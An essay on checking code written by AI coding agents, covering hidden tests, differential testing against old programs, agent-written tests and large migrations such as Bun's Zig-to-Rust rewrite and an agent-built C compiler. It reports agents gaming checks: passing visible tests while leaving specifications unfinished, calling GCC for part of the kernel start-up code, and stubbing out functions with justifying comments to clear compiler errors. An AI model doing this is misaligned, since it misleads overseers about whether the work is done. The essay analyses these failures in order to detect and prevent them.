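Suppose two test suites each catch 95% of honest mistakes. The agent can see and edit every test in the first. Someone other than the agent wrote the second, the agent can't edit it, and part of it is hidden and tests features in combination. The two suites are equally good for checking a programmer who makes honest mistakes, but the second could be much better for checking an agent under pressure to pass. Neither coverage nor a mutation score measures this difference.

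If newer models game tests less, that advantage should shrink but probably won't disappear. The falling rates are for deliberate shortcuts, which caused only a small part of the gap in SpecBench. Most of the gap came from agents that passed the visible tests but left the rest of the specification unfinished. More capable models do this less often, but even the best in the study had a gap. A team with time to write only a few more tests should therefore have someone other than the agent write tests that combine features, and keep them hidden from the agent.

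## Using the old program as the test: differential testing

Hidden tests take a lot of work to write because somebody has to work out the right answer for every input. When an agent rewrites a program that already works, the old program can supply those answers. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the original program as "a particularly useful oracle" for translating code. In differential testing, engineers run both versions on the same inputs and look for differences. A project with poor tests but a working program may therefore have a strong check for any task that should leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

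McKeeman (1998) described the method in *Differential Testing for Software* after using it at the computer maker Digital to test compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. He called the oracle problem "the ugliest problem in testing". He addressed it by running millions of generated tests on several compilers and having a person look only at the cases where the results differed.

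### From a difference to a regression test

Suppose an agent rewrites the shop's delivery function and turns `>=` into `>`. This loop compares the two versions on every whole-dollar order up to $1,000:

```python
for total in range(1001):
    if old_fee(total) != new_fee(total):
        print(total, old_fee(total), new_fee(total))
```

It prints `50 0 5`, because the old version ships a $50 order free and the new one charges $5. Nobody had to know the shop's rule or think of testing that amount.

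Most programs have too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers must choose which to use. If orders can include cents, there are 100,001 possible totals up to $1,000, and only one exposes this fault. A thousand random totals would have about a 1% chance of including it. Good generators therefore favour awkward values, such as the ends of a range. They also produce sensible inputs. McKeeman found that random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, and that he could test it much more deeply with generated programs that compiled and ran.

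Test inputs can also come from real data. Gulzar, Zhu and Han surveyed 117 engineers at Google for *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*. Teams there often sample records from live services, and about two thirds of the engineers used between 1,000 and a million records per test.

The next step is to run both versions on each input. About a fifth of the Google engineers saved the trusted version's output and reused it, which is similar to how characterization tests work.

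The comparison between the old and new programs has to cover everything that matters, including files and error codes. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) found that an AI translation of `head`, a tool that prints the start of a file, lost 4,095 bytes of the file in its own acceptance test. The test missed the loss because it sent the output to a simulated full disk, which left nothing to compare.

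An input that exposes a difference may be hundreds of lines long, of which only a few matter. McKeeman's software shortened such inputs automatically. It tried an edit, such as deleting a statement or changing a number to 1, and ran the test again. It kept the edit if the failure was still there and undid it otherwise, stopping when no edit helped. This typically cut a program of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations.

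The agent then fixes the fault, and the short input becomes a regression test. The comparison has to run again after each fix, because a common fault can produce so many mismatches that a rarer one goes unnoticed. A poorly tested project gains tests this way, each of which has already caught a real mistake.

Differential testing also makes it harder for an agent to game the tests. The agent can't special-case inputs that are generated after it finishes, so those inputs work as held-out tests that nobody had to write. It could still cheat by having the new program call the old one, so the final check should run the new program where it can't reach the old one.

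### The C compiler

The C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote in early 2026 is an example of the whole process. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for two weeks without internet access and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most existing suites, including the "torture tests" for GCC, a standard open-source compiler.

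Each agent could work on a different failing test until they reached the Linux kernel. Compiling it is one huge task, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini used GCC as a reference to split up the task. A script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files the new compiler had handled. If it didn't, the script gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again, which narrowed the search. The agents could then fix different bugs at the same time, though they also had to look for pairs of files that failed only together.

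The finished compiler could build a working kernel, but on one type of processor it still called GCC for part of the start-up code, because its own version of that code was too large. Carlini calls this cheating. A test that checked only whether the kernel started would not have revealed it.

Random programs soon exposed faults that the test suites had missed. John Regehr's research group at the University of Utah had built two tools, Csmith and YARPGen, that generate valid C programs. Each generated program makes many calculations and prints a number that depends on the results. The compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, according to a report on its GitHub page. At the Csmith rate, 20 random programs would have had about a 95% chance of exposing a fault. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 99%, since one long generated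 program tests a compiler in many ways at once.

YARPGen works out what each program should print while generating it, so it can test a compiler without a second one. Csmith can't do this, so it needs another compiler, or another mode of the same compiler, for comparison. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr usually compared compilers even with YARPGen (*Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, 2020), because shortening a program often changes the right answer, and comparing compilers avoids updating the expected result after every edit.

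Regehr (2026) ran YARPGen on the new compiler in a loop and reduced each failure to a short program. One of these programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3 and prints the result. The dividend fits in an unsigned 32-bit integer but not in a signed one, and one of the later fixes was to a division shortcut that confused the two types. Regehr doesn't program in Rust, so he gave the short programs to Codex and asked it to fix each bug and add a regression test. Codex's only other help was GCC and LLVM as reference compilers.

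After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no more wrong code, and a similar run with Csmith also found none. The Csmith result is particularly good evidence because Regehr had found the 11 bugs using only YARPGen, so Csmith was a held-out test of the repairs.

Regehr had half expected clumsy patches and was impressed by the fixes, but he says he doesn't know whether they are good beyond seeming to work, and he doesn't want to understand the compiler's code. The comparison made it reasonable to delegate the work this completely.

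Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the original code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) quotes his view that several design choices "suggest optimization toward passing tests". Regehr had thought the compiler might be too specialised for its original tests to be repaired, but 11 fixes were enough for the kind of code his tools generate. Lattner may still be right about the design, which comparing outputs doesn't measure. Regehr calls the bugs basic and says the compiler isn't even a useful prototype for people who work on production compilers.

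### What 200,000 clean runs establish

If each random program has a chance *p* of exposing a fault, the chance that *n* programs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run is the upper limit with 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 200,000 clean runs, the failure rate is probably below 3/200,000, or 0.0015% (about one program in 67,000). Before the fixes, the rate was about 5% for YARPGen programs and 14% for Csmith programs.

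The same calculation applies to the shop. If a team replays 200,000 randomly chosen past orders and the two versions agree on all of them, up to 15 of the next million orders could still get a different charge, provided future orders resemble past ones.

The limit gives less assurance about rare faults. Livinskii and colleagues observed that one compiler bug might appear in 1% of random programs, another in 0.01% and a third in 0.0001%. The table shows the chance of missing each kind.

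| How often the fault appears | Missed in 101 runs | Missed in 200,000 runs | Missed in 3 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 program in 100 | 36% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 82% | 5% |

A single overnight run would therefore miss a one-in-a-million fault about four times in five. Regehr would need to run YARPGen for about 15 nights to have a 95% chance of catching it.

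Running the generator for more nights would not expose faults that its programs can't trigger. The bound applies only to the kinds of programs the tool generates, and the 2020 version of YARPGen didn't generate strings, function calls within its calculations, or code that requests memory as it runs. Livinskii and colleagues note that every generator's biases eventually stop it from finding new bugs in a given compiler, even when bugs remain. After Csmith reached that point with GCC and LLVM, other methods still found many more. YARPGen and Csmith also produce only valid programs, so neither could have exposed the fault that SpecBench found in the agents' compiler, which accepted invalid programs.

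### Ladybird's JavaScript engine

Andreas Kling, the founder of the open-source web browser Ladybird, used a stricter comparison in early 2026 when he ported part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust with Claude Code and Codex. This part reads the JavaScript on a web page, builds a tree of its structure, and converts the tree into bytecode, the simple instructions that the rest of the engine runs. Kling required the two versions to produce identical output, byte for byte (Kling, 2026, *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*). This check can expose a mistake in the bytecode even when the page being tested happens to work.

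The outputs matched on 52,898 tests from test262, a conformance suite for JavaScript implementations, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks. He estimates it would have taken him several months by hand. By the end of February, the Rust version was on by default on all platforms (Ladybird, 2026). In August, Ladybird (2026) reported that the code for reading page styles and for drawing pages had also moved to Rust.

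The 3/*n* bound doesn't apply here, since neither the tests nor the pages Kling visited were a random sample of the world's JavaScript. Kling decided what to port and what the Rust code should look like, steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts, and had other models look for mistakes. He chose this part of the browser partly because it already had extensive tests. The port shows that exact comparison is practical for a large component, but it doesn't show how the agents would have done without him.

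Exact matching also left the new code more complicated than it needs to be, because the Rust version copies patterns from the C++ version to produce the same bytecode. Kling has put off simplifying the Rust code until the team is ready to retire the C++ version. Any clean-up that changes the bytecode will need a different comparison, such as whether scripts still give the same results.

### Testing the comparison

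Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now has a modernization plugin that automates much of this process. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes how the plugin extracts rules from the old code, asks the user to approve a plan, and writes the new version. It then runs both versions on identical inputs, with stated tolerances for rounding in decimal arithmetic, and generates further edge cases. It also plants defects to see whether the comparison catches them, as in mutation testing.

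The plugin ends with a verdict of PROVEN, PARTLY PROVEN or NOT PROVEN. PARTLY PROVEN comes with a description of what is missing, and NOT PROVEN means that something differed, a test failed or nothing ran. PROVEN is too strong a word for agreement on a sample of inputs, for the reason Dijkstra gave. Turner reports no figures on how often the verdicts are right.

Planting defects is worthwhile because a broken comparison can look just like a successful one. Hassnain surveyed 34 systems that use language models to translate C into Rust and found only one whose developers had tested its check on translations known to be wrong. For eleven systems, the developers had released both the original programs and their translations in a form that could run, so Hassnain compared them again on new inputs and found faulty translations from all eleven, with 160 defects in total. One translation of `tail`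 printed the last three lines of a file when it should have printed the last three bytes.

The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of these, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposed the fault. One system's tool, which passed 21 faulty functions, ran the new code on the number 12, considered only the values 0 and 1 for a copy of the original, and never reached the assertion that should have compared them. Running the tool on a few planted defects would have shown that it wasn't working. Anthropic's guide to large migrations (2026) advises testing a check on deliberately broken code before relying on it.

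Hassnain also planted bugs to measure how well the new comparisons detect them. The comparisons caught 91% of the planted bugs for one system but only 20% for another, so there are probably more than 160 defects.

### Where the method fails

Even a working comparison can miss bugs if it uses the wrong inputs. A system called Syzygy translated a file-compression program, and its developers reported that the translation passed a million random inputs. All of them were at least ten characters long. On an empty input, the original program writes a short closing block, but the translation writes nothing. By the 3/*n* rule, a million clean runs put the failure rate below 0.0003%, but only for inputs of the lengths tested.

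*SEDCoT* (2026) reports a similar gap for COBOL, an old language still common in business software. The researchers considered their dataset's tests too simple, so they generated 500 inputs for each program by altering the original ones. None of the AI translations passed every input. Many of the alterations cut data short or added unprintable characters, so some of the differences may not matter in practice.

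Real inputs avoid that problem but may be too few. Mike Krieger of Anthropic ported a Python tool to TypeScript without a large, reusable test suite like the one that helped the Bun rewrite. He had Claude run seven realistic scenarios on both versions and fix the new one until the results matched. Claude then wrote its own end-to-end tests and ran them for four nights, finding smaller faults that the scenarios had missed. Live data offers more variety, but privacy rules can restrict its use. Google doesn't let engineers run production data through code changes they haven't submitted.

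Differences are also hard to interpret when some of them are intended. If the shop raises its delivery charge from $5 to $6 during a rewrite, every order under $50 will differ, and an accidental change to one of them will be easy to miss. Google engineers complained of this kind of noise, and one said that differential tests "always require a human to evaluate results". A team can reduce the noise by finishing the rewrite before changing any behaviour, as Kling did.

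A perfect match can also be a problem, because it preserves the old program's bugs. In one of Hassnain's cases, the Rust translation was right and the original C was wrong, but the difference counted as a defect because the C program defined the expected output. This policy can be right when customers depend on the old behaviour. McKeeman wanted a replacement compiler to reproduce the old results, correct or not, to avoid upsetting existing users. But agreement is then evidence that the new program is compatible, not that it is correct. Programs written by independent teams, by contrast, seldom share a bug. Livinskii and colleagues say that two compilers very rarely give the same wrong answer, and that a third compiler would reveal the error.

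Some programs have no single right output. The C language leaves the result of certain operations undefined, such as using memory after the program has released it, so two correct compilers can produce different results. Shortening a test can introduce such an operation. This happened once to Regehr, and Codex went badly wrong trying to fix a bug that didn't exist. He noticed and discarded the work, but an unattended agent might have kept it. Hassnain guarded against this by counting a difference only if the C program passed checks for undefined behaviour and gave the same result under several compiler settings.

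Random numbers, timestamps and outside services cause similar trouble. One Google team compared a program with an identical copy of itself, and the test showed a significant regression. Comparing the old program with itself first is an easy way to measure this noise. A team can then use the same time and random numbers in every run, or allow small differences in the results.

If the output varies too much to compare directly, a team can compare overall scores. *From Translation to Superset* (2026) describes using a language model to port the Codex agent from Rust to Python. The first version passed 2,621 unit tests but solved none of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. After the developers fixed the faults the benchmark exposed, the port scored 42.5% and the original 47.5%. Similar scores are weaker evidence than matching outputs, since the two versions could succeed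 on different tasks.

Programs also store data and send it to outside services, so the comparison has to include what each version stored or sent. If both versions of the shop's checkout process the same order, the customer could pay twice, so each version needs its own copy of the database and stand-ins for the outside services. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) compared the databases that resulted from running the old and new versions of 12 features, which Claude Code had moved from Visual Basic to C# in a business system for shopping malls. All 35 database operations in the simple features matched, but 15 of the 65 in the medium ones did not, often because they involved several tables. The agent had worked in a single pass with no human feedback, so it had no chance to correct these differences.

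A new feature has no old program to compare with. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes a partial substitute, in which a model writes several versions of the same code and software compares them. Any disagreement means that at least one version is wrong, but versions that agree may all contain the same misunderstanding.

The old program can still be used to check everything the new feature shouldn't change. For example, after an agent adds international delivery, every domestic order should cost the same as before. A Google Search engineer called differential testing "the only sane way" to make sure a change to one feature doesn't affect more than a hundred others.

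## Whether agents can write the missing tests

An old program can't supply the right answers for testing a bug fix or a new feature, because its output is wrong in the first case and doesn't exist yet in the second. To delegate this work, a team needs tests of what the program should do. Ng and Reyes both argue that agents can now write such tests cheaply. Agents do write them quickly, but each test also needs a source for its right answer.

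### Where the expected value comes from

Suppose the shop gives members 10% off, but a programmer has written the rule as $10 off. A manager asks an agent to raise the project's coverage, and it adds this test:

```python
def member_price(price):
    return price - 10        # the shop's rule is 10% off

def test_member_price():
    assert member_price(40) == 30
```

The agent got the 30 by reading or running the function, but the correct answer under the shop's rule is 36. The test passes and line coverage is 100%. If someone corrects the function, the test will fail, and another agent told to make the tests pass might put the bug back. Banik and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which language models frequently made this mistake, writing tests that asserted what the code did instead of what it should have done.

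Programmers sometimes write such tests on purpose. Michael Feathers named them characterization tests in *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004), a book about changing old programs that have few tests. His method is to call the code in a test whose assertion is bound to fail, read the actual result in the failure message, and copy it into the assertion. This doesn't require knowing what the code should return, so an agent can do it for a whole module.

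For refactoring, the team wants tests that copy the code's current answers. Customers may rely on $10 off, and a refactor that silently changed it to 10% would be a regression. For a bug fix, a test that records the wrong answer will fail once the code is corrected. In most real fixes, some answers, such as `member_price(40)`, should change and nearly all others should stay the same, so someone has to say which recorded answers are wrong.

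### Making tests of current behaviour stronger

A characterization test can also be too weak to notice a change, for example if it checks only that `member_price` returns a number.

Meta avoids this by giving the model a particular fault to catch. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a written concern, which in the trial was a past privacy bug. A language model adds a similar bug to a copy of some existing code. If this copy, called a mutant, passes the existing tests and seems to behave differently from the original, the model writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant. The system runs the test to confirm both results, so every test that reaches an engineer catches at least one fault that the existing tests missed.

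The system processed 10,795 classes and produced 571 tests. Engineers reviewed 191 and accepted 73%, though they thought only 36% had much to do with privacy. Almost half of the 571 tests added no line coverage, so a team that judged tests by coverage would have discarded them. An older Meta system that aims only at coverage killed 2.4% of the mutants, while the new one killed 15%. The new system still missed most of the mutants, but it used Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, and a current model would probably do better.

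Meta calls these hardening tests. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, contrast them with catching tests, which pass on the old code and fail on a proposed change. In their more productive method, a model infers what a change is for and lists ways it could go wrong. For each risk, it creates a mutant, a version of the old code with that fault added, and writes a test that fails on the mutant. If the test also fails on the proposed change, the change has altered some behaviour.

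The failure doesn't show whether the engineer meant to change the behavior. The test that expects $30 would also fail if the engineer had correctly repaired the discount. Meta therefore filters the failures with fixed rules and AI judges, then asks the engineer about those that remain. Over about six weeks, the researchers contacted 41 engineers. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes, which is worthwhile if it prevents four serious failures. But Meta ran the system only on changes it had already rated as risky, and the 41 cases can't show how many bugs the tests missed.

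### Testing a program from its specification

A new program has no current behaviour to copy, so a test's expected results have to come from a specification. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line programs and asked for a complete test suite for each. The agents couldn't see the programs. The researchers ran each suite on a working version of the program, dropped any test that failed, and ran the rest on an average of 74 mutants per program, each breaking a single requirement. They also had the same models write the programs from the same specifications, and checked those programs with a reference suite.

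| Model | Tests that were valid | Mutants killed | Reference tests its own programs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The best models understood the specifications well enough to write mostly correct programs and tests, but their test suites still missed about half of the mutants. They often tested a feature only in its simplest form. For example, the code-search tool ast-grep can search several files at once, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test searched only one, so it missed a mutant that ignored the second file. Other tests had weak assertions. Claude Opus 5's test had a program generate a script for the Elvish command shell, but checked only that the script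 was long and mentioned certain commands. A mutant that generated a script for a different shell therefore passed.

Letting Sol run the working program as well raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%. So with a good specification, the agents struggled mainly with deciding what to test, rather than with working out the correct output. More computation helps with that. Raising Sol's reasoning effort from low to extra high increased its score from 31.3% to 46.5%, at about five times the cost. Pooling three models' test suites helped less: the combined suite killed 59% of the mutants, while Opus's alone killed 54% of the same set.

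These scores aren't comparable with the mutation scores of ordinary projects, because the researchers chose mutants that are hard to catch; 73% of them made only one test in the reference suite fail. A suite that misses half of these mutants could still catch most everyday mistakes. But few teams have specifications this good. Sol's score on 30 of the programs fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when it had to work from the developers' own documentation. Bug reports are often incomplete too. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which more than 70% of issues lacked essentials such as steps to reproduce the problem or a way to tell whether a fix had worked.

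### Telling a right fix from a wrong one

A test for a bug fix is usually expected to fail on the old code and pass on the correct fix. *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) also required agents' tests to fail on wrong fixes, most of them collected from other models' failed attempts. This extra requirement lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate on the C++ tasks from 43.8% to 25%. The rate for Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, fell from 22.7% to 4.5%, so about four in five of its tests that met the usual standard also passed on a wrong fix.

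Newer agents' tests reject wrong fixes much more reliably, but they also reject many correct ones. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 82,579 patches that agents had written for 619 tasks, about a third of them correct, and ran other agents' tests on them. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 85.9% and accepted 66.8%. The strictest measure required tests to reproduce the bug and classify every patch for a task correctly. Sol did best on this measure but succeeded on only 9.2% of tasks.

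In the earlier model of delegation, if 800 of 1,000 changes are correct, tests with Sol's rates would accept about 402 of those and 23 of the 200 wrong ones. That is 54 wrong changes per 1,000 accepted, about half the rate for a suite that catches 50% of wrong changes and accepts all correct ones. But the tests would also reject about 398 correct changes, and after each rejection an agent may try to fix code that already worked.

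The real figures for everyday work are probably better, because Lu and colleagues removed tasks that most agents found easy and required more than 100 patches to be judged without a single mistake, which is a severe standard. They also labeled the patches using the official tests, which can be arbitrary. In one task, the web server Caddy wouldn't start if a setting listed more than one address. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but Sol's test ignored it and accepted a patch that fails them. Sol's test also required an error message when the setting was empty, and so rejected a correct patch. Neither requirement was in the bug report. Sol invented the one about the error message, but only someone who knew the project could have said whether the order mattered.

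Training may reduce these mistakes. Lu and colleagues trained a small open model on examples of test writing, selected by how well the tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. Its score on their strictest measure rose only from 1.3% to 3.9%. It also became better at fixing bugs, and its average success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.5% to 71.8%.

### Agents' tests in real projects

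In everyday work, agents usually write tests as a by-product of some other task. Banik and colleagues counted an assertion as weak if, for example, it checked only that a result existed or that the output matched a saved copy. They found strong assertions in 18.2% of agents' changes to test files for new features and 25.6% of those for bug fixes. Reviewers seem to value strong assertions, since pull requests with several kinds of them had 28% higher odds of being merged than otherwise similar ones.

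Agents also use mocks heavily, as stand-ins for things the code depends on, such as a database or an outside service. A mock returns whatever the test's author specifies. This makes tests fast and repeatable, but the result means little if the real service behaves differently. If a test of the checkout page replaces the delivery function with a mock that always returns $5, it can't find the earlier mismatch between cents and dollars.

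In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits, or saved changes, made in 2025 in 2,168 code repositories. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. This doesn't necessarily mean agents overuse mocks, since the researchers didn't judge whether each mock was appropriate. Some of the other commits probably contain unlabeled AI-written code.

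### A separate tester, and a person's approval

An agent that tests its own code tends to check the cases it already considered while writing it. Sion and April had a Claude model build three small services, each with ten written requirements, and test its own work. A fresh session of the same model, without access to the builder's conversation or tests, wrote tests from the specification, then read the code and added more. The researchers planted 46 faults, one at a time, in correct versions of the services. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of them on average, and the separate tester's caught 95.4%.

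The builder usually handled the difficult cases correctly but didn't test them. In one service, it correctly tied records of past payment requests to the user, so that a repeated request wouldn't charge the user twice. The builder's tests never caught planted faults that tied this record, or a similar one, to a single login session. The separate tester caught them in 6 of 10 trials. A tester from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did no better overall than the builder. Using a tester that started fresh therefore seemed to matter more than using a different model, though GPT-5.5 may have been a weaker tester.

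In 91% of runs, testers who began with only the specification also raised at least one question about it, such as whether a blank payment identifier was valid. A person can answer these questions before the ambiguities cause bugs.

The experiment shows how often a separate tester would hold up a good release, but not how often it would stop a bad one, because the builder's final programs were all correct. After the researchers corrected a fault in their own test software, the separate tester's suite still blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs, even though only 0.7% of its tests were wrong. A low error rate adds up in a large suite. If each of 100 tests has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%. Someone other than the builder has to decide whether the program or the test is wrong.

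Having one agent write its tests before its code seems to help less. In *TDD inside the agent loop*, Böckeler, of the consultancy Thoughtworks, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 follow test-driven development, writing one failing test at a time and then the code to pass it. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the results with ordinary agent work without knowing which method had produced each. Over five rounds on three tasks, it found no clear benefit from test-driven development and more often judged the ordinary work better. Mutation scores did not differ meaningfully either. The test-driven runs processed at least three times as much text, though much of that was cheap rereading.

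Writing the test first also didn't make it independent of the code. Some tests got their "expected" answer by running the code they were meant to check, and another required the buggy result of adding a headcount to a dollar total. The trial was small, with ten test-driven solutions and six ordinary ones, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. But Böckeler's explanation is plausible. Writing a test first makes a person decide what the code should do before working out how to do it, whereas an agent can plan both at once.

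Böckeler now improves regression tests with mutation testing and has also tried an approval method that Ivett Ördög advocates. A small program shows each scenario in readable form, a person checks the outcome and saves it as the expected result, and any later difference needs new approval. In the shop, the scenario might be "member buys a $40 book, pays $30". A manager who can't program would see at once that $30 is wrong.

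People can approve general rules as well as single answers. Property-based testing checks a rule on many generated inputs. For the discount, one rule might be that no price is negative, and another that doubling the normal price doubles the member's price. The faulty function breaks the first rule by charging −$5 for a $5 item, and the second by charging $30 for a $40 item but $70 for an $80 one. Nobody has to work out the correct price of any item to find these failures. However, a function that gave 15% off would satisfy both rules, so the suite still needs at least one example with the right answer.

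### What formal proof would replace

Formal proof could replace the tests that compare code with its specification, provided the code can be formally verified. If the specification says that members pay 90% of the normal price, a proof checker will reject any proof that the $10 version satisfies it. Sion and April would accept proof in place of tests for critical requirements where the code is suitable.

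Kleppmann accepts that the specification can still be wrong, and an agent might derive it from the faulty function. An agent could also prove something true but unhelpful, such as that members never pay more than the normal price, so someone has to read the statement it proved. Writing the rule precisely also requires decisions that the shop may not have made, such as how to round $8.991, which is ninety per cent of $9.99.

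A proof also relies on assumptions about everything outside the code. The checkout could satisfy its specification and still charge customers twice if the payment company's service handles repeated requests differently from what its documentation describes. Only end-to-end tests or experience with the live system would reveal the mismatch.

### Which tasks new tests make safe to delegate

Tests written on demand can come closest to replacing existing ones in refactoring and migration, where the current program's behavior defines the correct results. Any deliberately introduced bugs that the new tests miss (surviving mutants) show where those tests are weak. The team should create the tests before the agent changes anything, then make them read-only.

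A bug fix needs characterization tests for the surrounding code and a few tests of the corrected behaviour. A person should confirm the expected results of the tests of corrected behaviour, which may take only minutes. Evidence from SWEPATCHTEST suggests that, without this check, the new tests would block a large share of correct fixes.

For a small feature with precise written requirements, tests written by a separate agent may be good enough if a mistake would be easy to fix. They are much less reliable for a large program with many interacting features, where even the best suites missed nearly half of the single-requirement faults in TestSuiteBench. Someone still needs to carefully read any change to payroll or billing, because an agent can write many more tests and still miss the combinations of pay rules that matter.

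New tests also can't show whether existing behaviour was intended. When Microsoft's agent made .NET reject the pattern `^*`, the reviewer learned from the existing tests that someone had chosen to allow it. A characterization test generated just before the change would have failed in the same way, but the reviewer couldn't have learned from it whether the old behaviour was deliberate or accidental.

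## Evidence from migrations between languages and platforms

A migration moves a program to another language, library or platform without changing what it does. The argument that human judgement sets the limit is weakest here, because nobody has to decide what the program should do. The existing tests also already check the behaviour that must be preserved, whereas a new feature starts with no tests. If agents' success depends on test coverage in any kind of work, it should do so in migrations. A successful migration is therefore weak evidence about new features, but a failure despite good tests would be strong evidence against the view that tests set the limit.

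### The Bun rewrite

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language where programmers release memory by hand. Bun often crashed or leaked memory because some code released it too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

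In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner reports that agents translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code, not counting comments, into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner works there, so he isn't a neutral source.

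He asked for a mechanical translation that kept the structure of the old code. He first spent about three hours with Claude writing rules for turning Zig patterns into Rust ones, and agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time worked through all 1,448 files. One agent translated a file, two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections.

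None of this code worked yet. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents fixed them one component at a time. Some agents removed errors by replacing functions with stubs, and justified the stubs in long comments. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says the stubs stopped within a few hours.

Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests work on a Zig or Rust version. Willison considers this crucial because it let the suite serve as a conformance suite. On Debian Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which execute 1,386,826 assertions. On the first run on the build servers, 972 of roughly 4,170 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, after every test had passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests were actually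 running.

He had watched the agents for most of the 11 days, changing their instructions when he saw a recurring fault, and had read much of the new code alongside the old. But the pull request added just over a million lines, and nobody read them all. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026) found no approving human review on the pull request. It is an outside analysis that relied on AI agents and has already had one serious error corrected.

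### What the tests missed

By July, users and the Bun team had found 19 regressions, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently in each.

One bug involved a line that updated a list of changed files inside an assertion. Zig runs the contents of an assertion in every build, but the Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler deletes from release builds, so those builds no longer updated the list. Similarly, in Python, `assert charge_card(order)` charges the card unless someone runs Python with the option that removes assertions. In Bun's release builds, the bug broke live reloading for some web projects that used React. To catch it, a test would have needed a release build, the right kind of project and a file that changed at the right moment. The reviewing agents were also badly placed to notice, because their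 job was to check that the Rust matched the Zig, and the two versions of the code looked equivalent.

Another bug came from a placeholder value. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and an agent had set the size of each block in that list to 64, with a comment saying that the real value would be set in a later phase, but it never was. The old value was 2,048, so the maximum number of names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and Bun crashed on some real projects that had more. The test suite evidently had no project that large. A search for unfinished work might have done better than a test here. According to michaellady, the agents had cleared every formal "to do" marker from the code by the merge, but this placeholder was marked only by an ordinary comment.

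The third is the kind of fault that differential testing finds easily. When Bun read text in a format that uses two bytes per unit, the old Zig version ignored a stray byte at the end, but the new version crashed. Running both versions on files of odd and even length, with the marker that identifies the format, would have exposed the difference. The Zig version still worked and could have shown the correct output, but michaellady found that the agents' workflow used only the existing tests and never compared the two programs' output. Sumner's team has since added continuous fuzzing of Bun's parsers, which had led to about 15 fixes by July, after 100 billion runs.

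### Undefined behaviour

The day after the merge, someone reported a fault involving undefined behaviour that would be hard to find with any number of ordinary tests. Undefined behaviour can also make the same program behave differently under two correct C compilers. For example, a program that reads memory after releasing it may pass every test, then fail when the compiler changes or the memory holds something else.

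Rust guarantees that ordinary code can't use memory after it has been released. Code that needs to bypass Rust's rules must sit in a block marked `unsafe`, and whoever writes the block has to make sure that code outside it still can't cause this error. Random Chaos summarises how Bun's `PathString` type broke that guarantee. A caller could create a `PathString` from some text, release the text, and then ask for it back. The caller would receive a reference to the released memory without having written `unsafe` anywhere.

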